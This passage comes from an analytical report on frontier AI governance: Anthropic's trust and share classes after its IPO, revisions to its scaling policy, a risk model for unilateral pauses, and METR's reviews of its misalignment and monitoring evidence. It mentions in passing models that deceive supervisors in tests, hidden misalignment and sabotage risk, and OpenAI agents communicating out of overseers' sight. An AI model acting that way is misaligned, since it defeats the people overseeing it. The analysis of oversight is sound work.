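The fifth position was vacant. Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise on the cover of its prospectus, but none of these four has made a career in that field. Kingston thinks the trust now represents foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, but notes that Bernanke has endorsed a book about that danger. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

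Governance experience still has some value. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and Bernanke has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions under political pressure. But when management tells a director that a model is safe enough, the director needs to know what to ask next, and trustees without that knowledge will find it harder to recognise a director who has it.

### Five classes of stock

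Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It divides money and votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general stockholder vote, at one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
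| T | The LTBT, which has one share | Election and removal of four of the seven directors, with a restriction on one of them | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has one share | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

The Class F share is the biggest change. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and the share was meant to protect them from outside stockholders. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the Class A vote. It disappears if fewer than three founders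 remain in the group for 90 days.

Founder control of this kind is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founder control, like control by a Danish foundation, protects a company from impatient stockholders but not from a rival with a better product.

The founders also have a great deal of money at stake, unlike the trustees. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. People this rich seem unlikely to risk a catastrophe for another billion dollars, but they may care a lot about whether Anthropic wins.

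### Who can overrule the trust now

The trust's own share has no expiry date, and the founders cannot use their 50.1% to elect or remove the trust's directors. However, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article, explains that one of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trustees' choice for this seat, or their attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct. If it does, Anthropic's employees decide the matter by a vote.

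This restriction means the trust cannot be sure of a majority. The board has seven seats, so the trust needs all four of its directors to outvote the other three, and it cannot freely choose the fourth. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do this through the designated seat, without abolishing the trust.

Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on a nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL, that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of director.

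It is less clear what happened to the investors' power to change or end the trust. The charter in force before the listing contained no such power, according to loops. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trustees and a large majority of several classes of stockholders. Any power to dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. In the prospectus, Anthropic considered what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist, which Reuters says was meant to "preserve long-term flexibility". That shows the trust need not be permanent, but it does not show that the 2023 override survived or what majority it would now require.

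Even if the override survived, outside investors may no longer be able to use it alone. If it required two-thirds of the general stockholder vote, it would fail without the founders, because everyone except the founders' company has at most 49.9%. With the founders, it would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes. If it required 85%, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes. Under either rule, the founders could block a move against the trust but would need other stockholders' votes to abolish it.

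If the agreement counted shares instead of votes, Amazon and Google could together block any change that needed a three-quarters majority, even though their Class N shares have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. These details are important for a trust meant to protect the public, but they are left in a private agreement.

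### Holding back a profitable model

To see how the rules might work in a serious disagreement, suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would bring in $5 billion in its first three months. In tests, the model sometimes appears to deceive the people supervising it. The trust's directors want to hold it back for further work, while the founders think the tests exaggerate the danger and a less careful rival is about to release something similar. The three directors elected by the general vote side with the founders.

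| State of the board | Votes to hold back | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats are filled and the trust's directors agree | 4 | 3 | Anthropic holds the model back |
| The designated director sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Anthropic releases it |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, under the charter in force before the listing |

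In the first case, the trust's directors win, and the founders' 50.1% does not help them because stockholders do not vote on releasing models. In the second, the trustees could try to replace the designated director, but if the nominating committee refused, employees would decide. The third case resembles the board's actual position from May until at least late October 2026.

The employees' vote would be hard to predict. Many own stock that a delay could make less valuable, but many also joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI. At OpenAI in 2023, staff got their way by threatening to resign. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role, which at least lets them settle a dispute without threatening to destroy the company. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes their stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

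The disagreement might also never reach the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice, but those directors have to learn about the problem in time and are free to disagree with the trustees. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, therefore oversimplifies when it states that the trust can stop company decisions.

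Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he is used to regulators who can keep a finished product off the market. That experience may be useful, though a drug company's board cannot normally vote to overrule the regulator.

Winning the vote might not settle the dispute either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can refuse when commercial and public interests conflict, and notes that OpenAI's directors quickly lost to staff and investors in 2023. If all seven of Anthropic's founders threatened to leave, the trust's directors would have to decide whether the company could do without them.

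### What the listing raised and what Anthropic owes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the public offering had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to stockholders who sold shares. Another $26 billion came from a private sale of Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Zinner estimates that Anthropic keeps about $117 billion after fees.

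Some of this money had already been promised. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced its earlier financing commitment by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier commitment. Five of the seven buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares give them no general vote, but their contracts include rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

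Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it raised. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Zinner's figure from the final prospectus is about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over many years, but $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September.

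For comparison, third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. It had grown 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz still found disappointing. The company therefore has to keep growing to meet its commitments comfortably, and it can grow only if customers continue to prefer its models to its rivals'.

Reports disagree about Anthropic's finances. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz calls it profitable. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive $3.9 billion, and he attributes an apparent loss of $80 billion to accounting. Anthropic had issued notes that would convert into stock, so the amount it owed grew as the stock became more valuable. Both descriptions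 can be right, since Mowshowitz is describing past results and the newspaper is describing planned spending.

These figures suggest that Anthropic could afford to hold back the model in the example. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, so losing $5 billion in sales could easily turn a quarterly profit into a loss. But $5 billion is only about 4% of what the listing raised. A delay of a few months would not threaten the company's survival, but one long enough for customers to move to a rival would be much more dangerous, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing capacity it had ordered expecting growth.

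The stock price adds a more immediate pressure. Anthropic told investors on the cover of its prospectus that its directors may put safety ahead of returns. If a safety decision reduces sales, the stock may fall. Shareholders can do little about it by voting, but they can sell, which makes the shares less attractive to employees and less useful for raising money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target, and the public has even more reason than investors to want to know.

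### How much power the trust really has

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large majority of investors can override the trust. Such a majority could end a fight as damaging as the one at Ben & Jerry's, and requiring one would protect the trust in ordinary disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter do not think the structure solves the underlying conflict between mission and profit.

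This is a reasonable defence of the 2023 design, but the listing weakens it. If outside investors now need the founders' consent, the override protects them only when the founders agree with them. The listing also suggests that investors may not have cared much about the override, since they paid more than expected for shares that give them almost no control. They may have trusted the founders to make money, or wanted a stake in a fast-growing company. Either way, Anthropic raised a record sum without giving outside investors control of its board. Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax their conditions to help it list. Anthropic's experience would make such a request harder to justify.

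The opposite objection is that the override made the trust useless. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. He was right that outsiders could not judge the override without knowing the required majority. The trustees would have had little independence if it was 55% but a lot if it was 95%. He also warned, with OpenAI in mind, that those who formally hold power in an AI company may not hold it in practice.

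The founders' power now seems a more urgent concern than Stein-Perlman's worry about stockholders. The founders run the company, hold most of the general vote and have a seat on the committee that can challenge one of the trust's appointments. Before the listing, one of them could also break tied board votes. The trust's publicly known actions are mostly appointments. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays, but no comparable evidence has emerged about Anthropic's trust.

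Still, the trust has real power. The founders have no vote over three of its directors, and a fourth could give the trust's directors a majority. Few founders with this much control accept such a risk. The trust should also become more important as the founders leave. Once the Class F share disappears, they will lose their guaranteed 50.1%, while the trust will keep its right to elect most of the board. Reuters reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But the founders will probably still be there to make the most dangerous decisions about AI if those decisions come in the next few years.

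A stronger trust would also lack an exact definition of what it had to protect. Anthropic's stated purpose requires it to act responsibly and to benefit humanity in the long term, but defines neither, so both sides in the example could argue that they were following it. The trust's directors could say that releasing a deceptive model is irresponsible. The founders could reply that a careful company must stay at the front to influence others, as they have believed since the beginning.

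A court would probably not settle the question. Delaware law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation decide how to balance profit and purpose, as long as they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not reach a decision that no sensible person would approve. The law therefore protects directors whether they release a dangerous model or hold back a profitable one.

The listing did make it easier to sue over this balance. To bring a case, stockholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May. Stockholders of a listed one need only $2 million of stock. An advocacy group with one wealthy supporter could now meet that requirement, and so could an investor who thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety.

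## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its replacement

For more than two years, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), included a rule about what the company would do if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026 but delayed the training of a new model nine months later.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level combined security against theft of the model with safeguards against its misuse. If tests showed that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the matching level in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Anthropic's promise for the case where it could not put the required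 precautions in place in time: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Scaling means training larger and more capable models.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was easier to check than OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it, because the pledge depended on tests of Anthropic's own models.

The pledge always had an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its precautions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the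 US government to act.

The pledge seems to have done some good without ever forcing a pause. Anthropic did the difficult work of implementing the third level, ASL-3, and 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them.

But Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under ASL-3, it decided that the level need not protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it did so because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and few employees could steal a model anyway. This reasoning is plausible, but the change came awkwardly close to the release.

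### What Anthropic dropped in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding precautions into the second group.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause |
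| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model can do a junior AI researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold |
| AI doubles the speed of AI progress | Stronger precautions required | Anthropic pursues its own safety goals, and recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety |

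The main reason Anthropic gives for replacing the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

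According to Williams and Freund, a second reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that its models were dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do a junior researcher's job, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so it did not simply use that finding to avoid work. However, the company removed the threshold when it was becoming hard to stay below it.

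### Roadmaps, risk reports and promises about rivals

Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with more openness. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, and publicly grades its progress on them. The goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one just because it is failing to meet it. By April it had met two goals, including launching some ambitious security projects. Progress on the next goals for those projects should be better evidence of whether the roadmap works, since starting a project is much easier than finishing it.

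Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a direct say in one kind of safety decision, in addition to their power to choose directors.

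Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors.

- If it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
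- If every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when competitive pressure is strongest and the public would most want a commitment. The first promise applies when Anthropic would lose little by pausing, and the second applies when everyone else is already being careful.

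### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could pause even when no promise required it. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This was not a commitment, but it corrected the impression that Anthropic had ruled out pausing on its own.

Version 3.2 followed later that month and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power. The trustees can now request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. The trustees have limited background in AI safety, which may make these powers harder to use well.

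In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, now requires Anthropic to disclose each time it removes something from a public report, but lets it show the complete version to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. Anthropic said it needed to protect very sensitive information as the company grew. Restricting access also means fewer people could notice if a public report is misleading.

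The same version redefined the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. AI help that only offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company has to revise definitions that prove faulty, but each revision also gives it a chance to move a threshold it is approaching.

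### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke a promise but was right to admit that it would not keep it. Some supporters of AI safety had accepted Anthropic's place in the AI race because they relied on its pledge to stop if its precautions fell behind.

Anthropic's staff encouraged this belief. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic obviously had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied them to the mast, like Odysseus resisting the Sirens.

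Defenders reply that Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy. Hubinger says he meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, concedes that the company misjudged how much progress governments and rivals would have made by now. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and joined Anthropic after it made the original pledge, argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely.

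The defenders are right about the wording, but a promise that a company can drop whenever it changes its mind does little to reassure anyone, and Anthropic benefited from people's belief that it had promised more. The 2024 exception doesn't fully excuse the change either, because it let Anthropic relax its precautions only if a rival had crossed a threshold first or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the recommended precautions, as long as it is not clearly ahead.

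Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the public had lost less than it seemed. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the pledge and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk. They prefer Anthropic's choice to drop the pledge openly and publish more about its models.

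They also have several criticisms. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and admitting those risks in a report would attract less attention than a pause. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own work. It could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before it releases very capable models. Version 3.2 partly addresses the self-grading complaint by letting the trust request an outside review.

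GovAI's analysis makes a good case that honesty is better than a pledge nobody will keep. But its defence of Anthropic is that competition would probably have prevented the company from keeping its best-known safety promise, and this damages the claim that developers are better custodians than governments. A mission that yields to competition in this way does not give a company a longer time horizon when it matters.

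### When pausing alone raises the total risk

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. This argument can be correct, even though it may sound self-serving, and a simple model shows when it is.

Suppose that a developer and a rival are racing to build a very powerful system, and that the risk of catastrophe depends on who finishes first. If the developer keeps going, it finishes first with probability s, and its system then causes a catastrophe with probability u. If it pauses to work on safety, it cuts its own risk to a, but its chance of finishing first becomes t. If the rival finishes first, the risk is b. The total risks are:

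Keep building: s·u + (1 − s)·b

Pause: t·a + (1 − t)·b

Pausing gives the lower total only if

t(b − a) > s(b − u)

If b = 10%, u = 6%, a = 2% and s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 4, or 2 percentage points, and b − a is 8 points, so a pause lowers the total risk only if t is above 0.25. These numbers, like all the others in this model, are illustrative and not estimates for any real company. Building without a pause carries a total risk of 8%. If the developer pauses and still has a 40% chance of finishing first, the total falls to 6.8%. If it pauses and has only a 10% chance of finishing first, the total rises to 9.2%, even though the risk from its own system has fallen from 6% to 2%.

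The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the developer thinks its rival is. The next table changes only b.

| Believed risk if the rival finishes first | Total risk without a pause | Chance of finishing first needed after a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | Any chance above 0 |
| 8% | 7% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 25% |
| 20% | 13% | 39% |
| 40% | 23% | 45% |

A developer that considers its rival no more dangerous than itself should pause even if this almost certainly means losing the race, but one that considers its rival reckless should give up almost no ground. Developers can easily believe a rival is reckless for bad reasons, because people tend to trust their own colleagues and know less about a competitor's precautions. If two developers each believe the other is more dangerous, at least one is wrong, but both will use the same argument to keep going.

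Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on its length. With the original numbers, suppose that a short pause lowers the developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 45%. The pause is worthwhile if it reduces the developer's own risk slightly, from 6% to below about 5.6%. A long pause that lowers the chance of finishing first to less than 20% raises the total risk even if it makes the developer's system perfectly safe.

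So the argument is much stronger against dropping out of the race than against a delay. A commenter on LessWrong, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends Anthropic with an example in which things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic builds quickly and 60% of the time if anyone else does, and concludes that stopping alone is a bad bet. That follows if stopping means giving up. But if Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to finish first without a pause, and a pause would halve the risk of Anthropic's AI going badly from 20% to 10%, pausing is better as long as Anthropic keeps more than a one-in-three chance of finishing first.

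The model also assumes that the rival ignores the pause. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. If a pause leaves the developer with a 20% chance of finishing first and b is 10%, the total risk is 8.4%, slightly worse than not pausing. If the pause leads the rival or its government to reduce b below 9.5%, pausing becomes worthwhile. Conversely, a developer that races may push its rival to take more risks.

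A joint pause avoids the problem. If the rival also stops and cuts its risk from 10% to 6%, and their chances remain equal, the total risk falls from 8% to 4%. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but said the leading developers would have to join and prove they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown.

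In the RSP, Anthropic accepts that outside bodies with authority over every frontier developer would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less to obtain such rules than its own reasoning called for.

### METR's reviews and the evaluators inside Anthropic

Under the new policy, the public depends on Anthropic's own account of its risks, so it matters whether outsiders can check that account. In its second *Risk Report* under the policy, published in August 2026, the company argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it is very unlikely to have missed serious misalignment throughout a model.

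METR, the nonprofit that also investigated OpenAI's agents, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

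This agreement is worrying because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, each new model weakens that argument and better safeguards must be ready in time to replace it, which is the problem the 2023 pledge was written to address.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it but did neither, which is to its credit given what they wrote.

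METR had much more access for a second project, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this danger. Reasonable people can evidently disagree about when a model crosses such a threshold, and the RSP leaves that decision to Anthropic.

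Readers cannot easily judge that disagreement themselves. METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may well be true, and publishing it could even intensify the race. But removing the evidence also means the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but not the open scrutiny that risk reports seemed to offer.

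Anthropic has since brought evaluators inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

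Six people who can move around a company and question its staff may notice things the company would not think to report. At OpenAI, staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the people who needed to know. An evaluator inside the company might have told those people sooner, if the evaluator's access had covered the right teams. But METR's staff, like OpenAI's assessors, need the company's continued permission and cannot stop a training run.

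### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced three measures that no published rule had required.

The first was a delay to pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve its alignment work and better protect the model against theft. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. He might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

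Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wrote that the pause would last until the company had better filters against misuse. As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as a small first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

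These measures are better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt its own interests.

Six weeks probably does not meet that standard. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will know more about how to do pretraining well when it starts.

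Both views can be right, because a company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers even if the underlying research has hardly slowed. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its AI model harder to steal, the extra security could matter a great deal even if dangerous abilities arrive only three days later. In the model above, a short pause needs to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile.

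It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors do not seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which gave it a reason to want good publicity. OpenAI had recently slowed down too, which made it safer for Anthropic to do so. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between training runs and would use its chips for later stages of training. There is no public evidence for this, and a third commenter thought that an insider would expose such a trick.

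The 14-day wait may slow AI development by more than 14 days. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more and more research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

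Critics wanted far more than a 14-day wait. Häggström had earlier compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland sees value in practising the technique, but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei himself wants lawmakers to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, so he apparently does not regard 14 days as enough either.

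The measures are also easy to undo. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it can end the wait, restart releases or begin pretraining without any outsider's consent. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this objection to earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. The 2023 pledge had at least been predictable, because outsiders knew in advance what would make Anthropic stop. In January the company will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to continue, and by then its rivals may be training their next models.

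## Google, Meta and xAI: developers with no trust or foundation in control

OpenAI and Anthropic have each kept some promises and dropped others, but their records alone cannot show whether the foundation or trust at each company made a difference. Google, Meta and xAI also train frontier models, but none of them has such a body. If these bodies lengthen a developer's time horizon, Google, Meta and xAI should abandon their promises sooner and sacrifice less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

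### Founders who hold the votes

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of stock with ten votes per share. According to its annual reports, this gives the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half the votes, so together they can stop outside stockholders from replacing the board. In a 2004 letter to investors, the founders described this structure as "designed for stability over long time horizons". The argument for Anthropic's trust is much the same, though its trustees own no stock.

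At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes but only about 13% of the stock. Founder control like his can let a company keep funding a project through years of losses. Meta's division for virtual reality headsets and smart glasses lost $13.7 billion in 2022, when Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds. Zuckerberg kept funding the division, which lost $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024. Few chief executives who depended on outside stockholders could have done that. But he was waiting for a profit, so this is weak evidence of whether he would accept losses to protect the public.

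Elon Musk's xAI had a public mission but no one independent to protect it. Musk registered it as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and a month later turned it into a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", and The Decoder reported that the law would require it to publish a yearly account of its public impact. xAI gave up this status in May 2024 without announcing the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, through a CNBC report that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays. In May 2025, xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court, in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its mission.

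SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion. SpaceX is a Texas corporation with Musk as chief executive, according to its May 2026 registration statement. Musk held nearly 80% of SpaceX's votes before the merger, according to regulatory filings from that time.

Having a trust or foundation in control makes a difference on this point. OpenAI could not drop its mission so quietly, because its Foundation would have to approve the change and give California's attorney general advance notice.

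### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google came close to having a mission body. When it bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board as conditions of the sale. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in 1843 magazine that the agreement went further than people had realised and would have put the board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. Google never published the names of the board's members.

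The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They had considered a legal structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little leverage because it depended on Google for money and had lost £477 million in 2019.

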